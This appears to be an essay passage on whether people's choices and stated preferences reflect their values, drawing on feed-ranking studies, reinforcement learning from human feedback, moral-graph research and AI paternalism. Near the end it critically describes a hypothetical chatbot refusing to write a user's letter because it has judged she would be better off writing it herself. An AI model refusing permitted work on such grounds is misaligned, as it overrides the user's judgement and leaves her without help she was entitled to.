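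Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. The posts people liked or shared tended to express values they held, but the posts they replied to hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A woman who keeps telling strangers that they are wrong about immigration may therefore get more posts from people like them. The evidence is thin, with only 961 actions by 149 people, but it shows how one person's choices can differ in how well they reflect her values.

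### People also say what sounds good

People like to make a good impression, so when someone's choices differ from what she says she wants, her choices may reflect her values better than her words do. A man who tells a researcher that he wants fewer angry posts, and then reads every one he is shown, may be struggling with himself like the nurse, or he may enjoy angry posts, see nothing wrong with them, and know that it sounds bad to say so. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements partly for this reason, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

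They also built a feed for each user from the posts that the user said they wanted. These feeds were less angry and contained less political hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the reduction was in hostility towards the user's own side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If people had only been trying to sound good, they would presumably have turned down both kinds. Their answers seem to have been fairly honest, but an honest answer can express a taste rather than a value. (Each feed drew on only about twenty posts, so there may have been few friendly posts from the other side to ask for.)

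Other researchers have found that people sometimes accept offers to restrict themselves because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they haven't understood the offer. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept adjusting and using their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them more also reported more trouble with self-control in other ways. Politeness or confusion is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

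But a sincere limit may still not express the person's own values. A woman might restrict her evening videos only because her husband sneers at them, just as the nurse might long for sobriety only because her mother disapproves of her. To find out, someone would have to ask the woman why she set the limit, preferably in private.

### How language models learn from preferences

Developers of chatbots face the same difficulty with far more data. They first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing, and then usually train it further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People, often paid contractors, compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Some newer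 methods omit the reward model but learn from the same kind of comparison.

The reward model usually relies on a formula that connects scores to choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

probability that a person picks A = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay that is due tomorrow. Answer A is a finished essay, and answer B helps him plan his own. If 70 per cent of people pick A, the formula gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B. The difference is the same whether those people were tired and wanted the easy option or were committed to the principle that adults should get the help they ask for. Among the 30 per cent who picked B, a lifelong teacher who cares deeply about learning counts as much as someone who slightly prefers short answers.

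*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) criticises the method because a comparison leaves out why a person chose an answer, how strongly she preferred it, and whether she was thinking of herself or of the public. The paper mentions InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Contractors judged whether its answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and training then combined these judgements into one signal.

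A single score can still partly reflect values. If the people comparing answers judge by what they think matters, the scores will tend to follow their judgements. The score also depends on the request, so a reward model can learn to prefer answer B when the student says he wants to become a better writer. But developers can't tell from the scores which comparisons came from commitments and which from passing wants, so they would have to collect that information separately.

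Researchers can ask people to describe what they want, though the answers also need interpreting. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the answers of 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, made by 49 per cent, but some of these people wanted sources for claims, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to give unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked, a distinction people can't express by choosing between two answers.

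### Are preferences good enough?

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to using preferences as a stand-in for values, mainly because preferences "bundle values with other signals". If a man puts his career before his friends, his choices look the same whether he is ambitious or afraid of disappointing his father. A list of preferences also leaves out how a person's reasons fit together. It can show that a woman ranks honesty above politeness, but not that she does so because she thinks honesty makes trust possible.

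Some economists and philosophers try to correct for this by ignoring choices that people make when they are addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide which circumstances disqualify a choice, and that preferences alone can't settle this. The phone experiment suggests that they overstate the problem, since participants showed which of their own choices they wanted to prevent. But we still need a reason to favor a participant's decision to set a limit over their later desire to break it. Watson similarly objected to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is only another desire.

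Two literature reviews suggest that researchers often pass over these questions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied and were often shallow. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. However, they chose the papers by starting with four influential works, most of them about training AI on human preferences, and collecting later papers that cited them. Such a sample was likely to rely on preferences, so the result may not hold for the whole field.

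The usual defence of preferences is that choices are at least observable. Two people who disagree about whether a man values his career can agree that he went to the office on Sunday. Choosing also means giving something up, whereas anyone can say they value friendship without giving up anything. These are good reasons to keep collecting data on choices and to doubt anyone who claims to know what people value without looking at what they do. They don't justify equating choices with values, because we can observe that the man went to the office without knowing why. Milli and colleagues point out that companies can use both what people choose and what they say, and that some already combine engagement with survey answers.

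### Asking people what they value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect values directly. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you value.

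The study recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three messages that someone might send to a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do, a parent complained that a ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and a third person asked what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol had used on 6 January 2021. Each participant then told an interviewer, a chatbot running on GPT-4, what an AI should consider when replying.

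People often began with a rule or a slogan. The interviewer asked what they paid attention to when making similar choices, when they had lived by the value, or whom they admired for it. It then wrote a *values card* with a title and a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. One card might direct attention to ways of helping the girl make her own decision, and another to more experienced people she could talk to. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

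Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from acting on one value to acting on another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The result was a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then D also gains from the support for A, which would not happen in a simple vote count.

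Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt the process had represented them well. When the researchers showed people where their value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its place was fair. The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion, and it rose in the ranking as more people took part. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand.

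These figures show that people liked the process, but not that the cards were accurate. People readily accept flattering descriptions of themselves, and nobody checked the cards against what the participants did in their own lives. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which Klingefjord and colleagues admit may have influenced the votes. A man who begins by saying that the Bible forbids abortion might finish with a card about consulting trusted mentors. The interviewer may have found what he really cares about, or it may have replaced his value with a milder one. People who started with more ideological answers felt at least as well represented as others, which is some evidence for the first interpretation.

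*Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, turns the idea into a research programme. Edelman and colleagues argue for "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value, roughly as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence, but leave people to decide which values to hold. If a user mentioned healthy living, an assistant built on such a model would ask whether she cares about enjoying exercise or about improving her test results. Other proposals include agents that negotiate with companies for thousands of customers and pay according to how much the customers benefit, and AI representatives that use moral graphs to respond quickly to new situations. Most of this is still theoretical, and the paper leaves open how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think about her values or manipulating her.

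Edelman and colleagues say that their approach doesn't impose any single idea of a good life, but that may be hard to achieve. They give acquiring wealth as an example of a merely instrumental aim that a model should leave out, yet a miser loves money for its own sake. If the interviewer accepts this, the model has to include a value that most people find foolish. If the interviewer keeps asking until he says something more respectable, it has begun to choose his values for him.

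### When people get what they want

In *An immediate danger from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a professor worries that AI is already revealing what people care about. Many students use it to do their coursework, which defeats the purpose. The professor thinks it is generally good for people to get more of what they want and also good for them to develop their minds, and had hoped the two would coincide. Perhaps many students don't care about learning.

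The professor also considers a kinder explanation. Students may value education but give in to temptation, or fear falling behind classmates who cheat. There is no "true values" box in their heads to check, but possible signs include guilt and a willingness to accept changes that would remove the temptation. A university could hold a secret ballot on whether to replace essays with exams in a room without computers. A student who cheats but votes for the exams probably wants to learn, or at least to end the competition. A vote against them is harder to interpret, since the student may just be bad at exams.

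An AI that acted on such guesses would risk *paternalism*, overriding someone's choices for her own good. If a chatbot refuses to write a letter because it has concluded that its user would be better off writing it herself, it replaces her judgement with its own, which may rest on poor evidence. A compulsory time limit on social media would also restrict the 42 per cent of participants in the phone experiment who didn't want to change their habits. Some of them may be wrong about themselves, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

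The objection is much weaker when the person chose the restriction. Allcott and colleagues recommend help that brings people's behaviour closer to their own long-term preferences and leaves them as free as possible, for example by requiring apps to include time limits that users can set. An assistant could treat the student's request for an essay differently if he had asked it in September not to write any for him. Ignoring that instruction would mean siding with what he wants tonight against what he asked for earlier. The assistant could let him cancel the instruction with a day's delay, as in the phone experiment, so that he could change his mind but not on the night before a deadline.

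A student who has thought about learning and doesn't value it is a different case. The professor may be right that an education would be good for him, but that gives an AI that serves his values no reason to refuse to write his essay. The university can still insist that he write it himself, because employers rely on his degree as evidence of what he can do, and other students have worked for theirs. Those reasons concern other people, so acting on them isn't paternalism.
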